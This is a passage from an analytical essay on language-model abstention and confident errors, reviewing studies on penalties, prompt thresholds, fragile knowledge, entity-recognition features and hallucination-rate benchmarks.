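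Training with penalties changes abstention much more reliably than stating them in a prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties λ for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34.4%. The totals suggest that the model trained without a penalty could solve about 75% of the problems that the model trained with a penalty of 10 declined. But at that penalty, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 91%, so declining a problem with a 75% chance of success is the right decision, even though it withholds many right answers.

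With a penalty of 1, refusals were more closely related to inability. The version without a penalty solved only 33.6% of the problems that the penalized version declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems. At this penalty, a model should decline any problem it has less than a 50% chance of solving.

A model can also decline a question it can answer because a single attempt failed. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model with a penalty of 1 on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. On the first attempt, it solved 77.5% of them and declined 19.5%. When each refusal triggered another attempt, up to 64 in total, it solved 92.5% and declined 0.5%.

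Ordinary training can reduce abstention. If it gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained for reasoning with versions that lacked this training. On questions where a model should not give a definite answer, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Across the 20 models tested, all of them now old, most abstentions were appropriate. Needless abstentions seem to have been a smaller problem for these models when the prompt did not encourage caution.

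### How format and confidence can both matter

Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention with a simple rule:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) ÷ τ)

Here C is the model's confidence and T is its threshold. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when C and T are equal, and τ determines how gradual the rise is. Suppose a model's confidence is 90% on one question, 65% on another and 40% on a third. If T is 50%, it will usually decline only the third. If a warning in the prompt raises T to 77%, it will usually decline the second too, although its confidence has not changed.

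The two studies are compatible on this account. Ling and colleagues changed the format of the same problems, so they mainly observed changes in the threshold, T. Kumaran and colleagues compared different questions under the same prompt in their second phase, so they mainly observed the effect of confidence, C. Each study also contains some evidence for the other factor. In Ling and colleagues' study, models abstained more on harder problems, where their confidence was presumably lower. In Kumaran and colleagues', Gemma hardly responded to the threshold until the researchers reworded the instruction.

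The rule fits Moon's small models less well. A model with fixed confidence that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one. Without the added line, some of these models were inconsistent in this way on up to 40% of questions. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly. They barely used the threshold even when given the probability, so better knowledge of their own accuracy would not have helped them much.

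A high T makes a model resemble Ambardekar's cautious Saraswati. A model would resemble Radford's Jean only if it underrated its own answer. There is a little evidence that GPT-4o judges its answers poorly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55 for telling right answers from wrong ones, yet it helped to predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for token probabilities. GPT-4o may therefore abstain on some questions because it misjudges answers that it had right. To count any of these abstentions as a KK failure, researchers would have to show that GPT-4o gives the same answer without a list of options and still denies knowing it when the prompt contains no warning.

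## Confident errors

A confident false answer violates negative introspection, not KK. But the model may also have had the right answer. In that case, an explanation must cover both why the model was sure of the wrong answer and why it did not give the right one.

### Errors with and without the right answer

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into four categories, based on whether the model has the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one.

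| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The scheme grew out of two earlier papers by overlapping teams. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test of whether a model has the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) added the measures of certainty.

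To test whether a model has an answer, the researchers show it three solved examples and then a question, and collect six replies. One reply consists of the most probable tokens. They sample the other five at a temperature of 0.5, which favours probable tokens more than ordinary sampling does. The model counts as having the answer if all six replies match the reference answer exactly, and as lacking it if none does. The researchers set aside the cases in between, which made up less than 6% of the questions. By this test, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had about two thirds of the answers to one set of trivia questions and about a third of the answers to a harder set.

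In their 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues next repeated the questions a model knew the answers to, with a new introduction and only one solved example. Some introductions told the model to be accurate. Others imitated a particular kind of person, such as a nervous grandmother, or described two students who only need to pass a test. A more realistic group included plain requests for help with a tricky question. The models got between 4% and 14% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the introduction. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. When the researchers also put false answers to other questions before the test question, the error rate rose to as much as 24%.

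The researchers measured how certain the models were of these wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and how much the answer's meaning varied over repeated samples. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. By these cutoffs, between 9% and 43% of the errors counted as certain.

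These percentages cover only the errors that models made on questions they had already answered correctly six times. With realistic introductions, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to about 9% of the harder questions whose answers it had. By the first measure, it was certain of about 40% of those wrong answers, so certain errors affected fewer than 4% of these questions. On the easier set, the figure was about 1%. Both estimates are rough because the two parts of the study used slightly different prompts and scoring.

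An answer can also count as "certain" at a fairly low probability. In one test in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the best cutoff for Mistral was only 0.5. Instruction tuning gave wrong answers higher probabilities. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the original model and at least 0.9 in the tuned model.

Any imperfect confidence signal is likely to leave some errors above the cutoff. In the earlier worked example with an AUROC of 0.86, 23% of the wrong answers were above the best cutoff of 0.75. That is well within the range of 9% to 43%, so the percentages alone are not evidence of a special kind of error.

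Simhi and colleagues anticipate this objection and test whether the same questions produce confident errors under different introductions. For Mistral on the harder questions, the sets of confident errors under two introductions overlapped by 41% on average (the number of shared errors divided by the number in either set). Randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 14%, so chance does not explain why some questions repeatedly produce confident errors.

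### Knowledge overridden or fragile

The Greenland error has two possible explanations. Llama may have known the right animal, but something in the new introduction overrode that knowledge, much as a distracted person may call a colleague by the wrong name. Or Llama may have only slightly favoured the polar bear, so a small change was enough to switch its answer.

A model can give six right replies even if it only leans toward the right answer. Suppose it gives the right answer 70% of the time under ordinary sampling and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, and that each answer is a single token. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which raises the share of right answers to 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%. The most probable reply is right, and the chance that all five sampled replies are also right is 0.845⁵, or about 43%. The model would therefore often pass the test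 on a question that it gets wrong 30% of the time under ordinary sampling.

All six replies also come from the same prompt. When Simhi and colleagues varied the details of their test, the results agreed on 92% to 94% of questions on average, but agreement fell to about 80% when they left out the solved examples. The new introductions came with one example instead of three, so having fewer examples may have caused some of the errors. WikiProfile is stricter, since a model has to succeed on four versions of a question to count as knowing the fact.

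At least 86% of the answers that passed the test survived each kind of introduction, so most were fairly robust. The errors come from the rest, where one would expect to find the fragile answers. The errors also depended heavily on the wording. For any two kinds of introduction, fewer than half of the questions that a model got wrong under at least one were questions it got wrong under both.

The researchers checked their classification by steering the models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states on right and wrong answers, and added it at 48 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions whose answers the model had, and less than 8% on those whose answers it lacked. They argue that steering adds no facts, so it can help only if the model already has the right answer. The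 contrast was less clear for Gemma on the harder questions with the introduction about the two students, where steering corrected 7% of one group and 5% of the other.

The contrast was larger with a simpler remedy in the 2024 paper, in which Simhi and colleagues added a sentence asking for factual and precise answers. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite having the answer, but only about 1% to 3% of other errors.

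These results show that the classification captures a real difference, since the right answer can often be recovered in one group but rarely in the other. They do not show that anything overrode the model's knowledge, because a fragile answer could be recovered too. The selection of questions also favours this outcome, because a model that was right six times under one prompt and wrong under another has a fair chance of being right under a third, whatever its wording. The extra sentence asking for accuracy corrected 17% to 34% of the errors made under an instruction to be accurate, so the change of wording seems to have mattered more than the request itself. A comparison with steering in random directions would show how much of the correction is due to the particular direction.

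The size of the shift is better evidence of overridden knowledge. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, a small change could reverse the proportions, and with a cutoff of 0.5 the wrong answer would count as certain. It is harder to see how a small change could lead a model that had answered correctly six times to give a wrong answer with a probability of 90%. Such cases are the best candidates for overridden knowledge, and they seem to be more common in instruction-tuned models.

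Yet in some of these cases, the model may mostly hold the wrong answer. If it gives the same confident wrong answer after several everyday introductions, and the right one mainly after three solved examples, the prompt with examples may be the exception. Williamson holds that knowledge must survive slight changes in a person's situation. If an ordinary request for help counts as a slight change, Llama did not know Greenland's national animal in the first place. Either way, the error is not evidence of a KK failure, because nobody asked the models whether they knew the answers.

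The models' hidden states contained some information about these errors. A probe trained to separate them from right answers under one introduction lost less than 5 percentage points under another. Probes also detected errors the model was certain of nearly as well as the rest, while methods that rely on the model's certainty did much worse.

### Errors that look like recall

Other errors leave much less trace in a model's hidden states. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model can produce a falsehood in almost the same way as it recalls a fact. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may associate the two strongly. This association is helpful when the question is where Obama taught law, but misleading when the question is where he was born (Honolulu). The model uses the same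 association in both cases, so its hidden states may look alike whether the answer is true or false.

The paper's own, slightly different example gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as the true sentence, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The association with Chicago can evidently mislead people as well as models.

The paper contrasts Obama with Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has no information. If the model says she was born in Portland, the answer has little to do with her name. Cheang and colleagues call such errors unassociated, and they call errors like the one about Obama's birthplace associated.

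The experiment used 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To classify an error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. The error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B answered 3,506 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

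The researchers then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROC of five signals for Llama.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe of the hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
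| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Agreement among five sampled answers did no better than the probes, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

Page views, shown in the last row of the table, contain no information about what happens inside the model, yet they identified unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 5% were right. Among the most-viewed, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were right. Much of the apparent success in detecting ignorance may therefore come from recognising obscure names.

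Training a model to refuse also failed to catch most associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. This was close to the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors raised its refusal rate for such questions only to 33%.

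Associated errors resemble right answers partly because the method selects errors that depend on the person's name as strongly as right answers do. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that disturbing the hidden states directly, which was not part of the selection, also affected the two groups alike. They did not check whether the model had learned the right answer. If it names the wrong man as an actor's father, it may give the right name when the question is worded differently, or it may never have learned it. The associated errors could therefore include both kinds of error that Simhi and colleagues distinguish.

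For associated errors, this study provides no support for the claim that a model knew it did not know someone's date of birth. That claim requires at least some signal of ignorance that the model could use, and the researchers found none. The best probe scored 0.69, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on, and training the model to refuse mostly failed. The researchers did not ask the models how confident they were, and other methods may find more.

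The evidence is somewhat stronger for mathematics problems that lack necessary information. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave such problems to five reasoning models, which correctly declined to answer between 17% and 54% of them. By the end of the reasoning, a probe of the hidden states could usually distinguish these problems from answerable ones with more than 80% accuracy. Some models kept reasoning until they ran out of space. When the researchers interrupted them and demanded an answer, they said "I don't know" at some point on more than half of these problems.

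But a problem with a missing number is unanswerable for everyone, so a model that notices the gap has learned about the problem rather than the limits of its own knowledge. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and the models often could. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had already been told in the request that the problem had no answer.

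### How a familiar name could cause both mistakes

One mechanism could explain both why a model answers when it should decline and why it declines when it could answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and found that it declines by default. A set of features, or patterns in the hidden states, responds to names the model recognises and inhibits this default.

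The directions that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 seem to play a similar role. The researchers identified them in the model before it was trained to chat or decline questions, but the same directions affect refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing ability to recognise names. When the researchers removed the unknown-name direction from the smaller model's weights, it declined far fewer questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the known-name direction had only a slight effect on average, and the results were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

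If familiarity with a name decides whether a model answers, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The name is familiar | Right answer | Invented answer |
| The name is unfamiliar | Needless refusal | Appropriate refusal |

Suppose a model has learned a great deal about a famous footballer, but not his mother's name. When a user asks for her name, the footballer's name suppresses the model's refusal to answer. The model has to write something, so it makes up a plausible name. Now suppose that all the model has learned about the bassist Bobby Paterson is that he formed the band Love and Money. His name may be too rare to suppress the refusal, in which case the model declines to say which band he formed, even though it has learned the answer.

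The second case could plausibly cause KK failures, because the model would be judging whether it knows a fact by whether it recognises a name. In Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing, people rely on familiarity in a similar way.

The evidence is better for invented answers than for needless refusals, because the intervention that made Gemma decline questions about famous people also interfered with its recall. A cleaner test would use questions about obscure people that the model declines but answers correctly when forced to answer. If removing the unknown-name direction stopped the refusals and left the answers unchanged, the direction would be causing the model to refuse questions it can answer.

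Cheang and colleagues' results fit this account. Associated errors were much more common for well-known people. Unassociated errors mostly concerned obscure people, and a model trained to refuse using those errors rarely refused questions that led to associated ones. But the study did not look for known-name features in its models, so the link to such features is only a guess.

Familiarity with the name cannot explain why Llama gave the wrong animal for Greenland. The question and the name were the same under both introductions, so the name should have been equally familiar both times. Errors that appear only when the introduction changes need another explanation, such as the answer being fragile.

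A later Effective Altruism Forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeats part of the work on Gemma in other languages. It reports that several languages share features for recognising names, spread over layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model sometimes got facts wrong and confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but steering still worked. This suggests that the features register whether a name is familiar, not whether the model's associations with it are true.

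### Why a low rate of wrong guesses is not enough

A model that declines by default will make few errors even if it is bad at judging what it knows. This matters for interpreting the best-known public comparison of how often models guess, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company, which evaluates AI models, reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

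hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It counts wrong answers regardless of the model's confidence, so not all of them are confident errors.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, according to the October 2026 post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% at maximum effort, according to the post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. A model with a high rate can still be right more often than wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 now gives far more right answers than wrong ones, whereas Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*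 (2025), which announced the original test, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

This follows from the net score that Artificial Analysis also publishes. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one, and a refusal scores zero. If a is the share of right answers and h is the hallucination rate, the net score is a − h(1 − a). Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, and left the rest unanswered or partly answered. Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and rate of 50% imply about 65 right and 17 wrong.

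Per 100 questions, Gemini therefore made about 13 fewer errors and gave about 7 fewer right answers. The published figures don't show whether it lacked those seven answers or had them but did not give them.

A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell which questions it can answer. Suppose a model would get 60% of questions right if it had to answer, but it declines 90% of them at random. Out of 100 questions, it gets 6 right and 4 wrong and declines 90, so its hallucination rate is 4 ÷ 94, or about 4%. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

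We could identify the random model by its low accuracy. But even accuracy and the hallucination rate together may not show that a model declined questions it could have answered correctly. The two imaginary models in the next table give the same replies to 100 questions and differ only in how they would have answered the questions they declined.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 59 | 59 |
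| Wrong answers given | 5 | 5 |
| Questions declined | 36 | 36 |
| Declined questions it would have got right | 2 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 12% | 12% |
| d′ | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Model A gives 59 of its 61 right answers and only 5 of its 39 wrong ones. Model B gives 59 of its 84 right answers and 5 of its 16 wrong ones. Model A is far better at telling which of its answers are right, but the two models have the same accuracy and hallucination rate. Measuring the difference requires asking the declined questions again without allowing a refusal, and correcting for lucky guesses. Even then, the 25 right answers Model B withheld would only be candidates for KK failures, because the model might recognise that it knows them when asked directly.

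A high rate of confident errors also does not show that a model cannot judge its own answers. Its prompt or training may favour answering, giving it a low threshold for responding. ChatGPT Astra declined most of the answerable Arctic questions in Wilcox and colleagues' test, which suggests that it is not generally unable to decline, though that test may have used a different version of the model.

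Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts and details missing from a document. They measured how often each model abstained or hedged, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer. Models that did well on one measure did not reliably do well on the other, although 14 models are too few to rule out a connection. One would expect this if a model's threshold for answering is separate from its ability to judge its own answers.

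Some of the obscure questions used for the restraint score have true answers that a model may have learned. A model that states such an answer plainly loses as many points as one that invents an answer, while a model that knows the answer but declines to give it gets full marks. A third score avoids this problem by penalising only plain false answers, but none of the three scores counts the correct answers that a model withheld.
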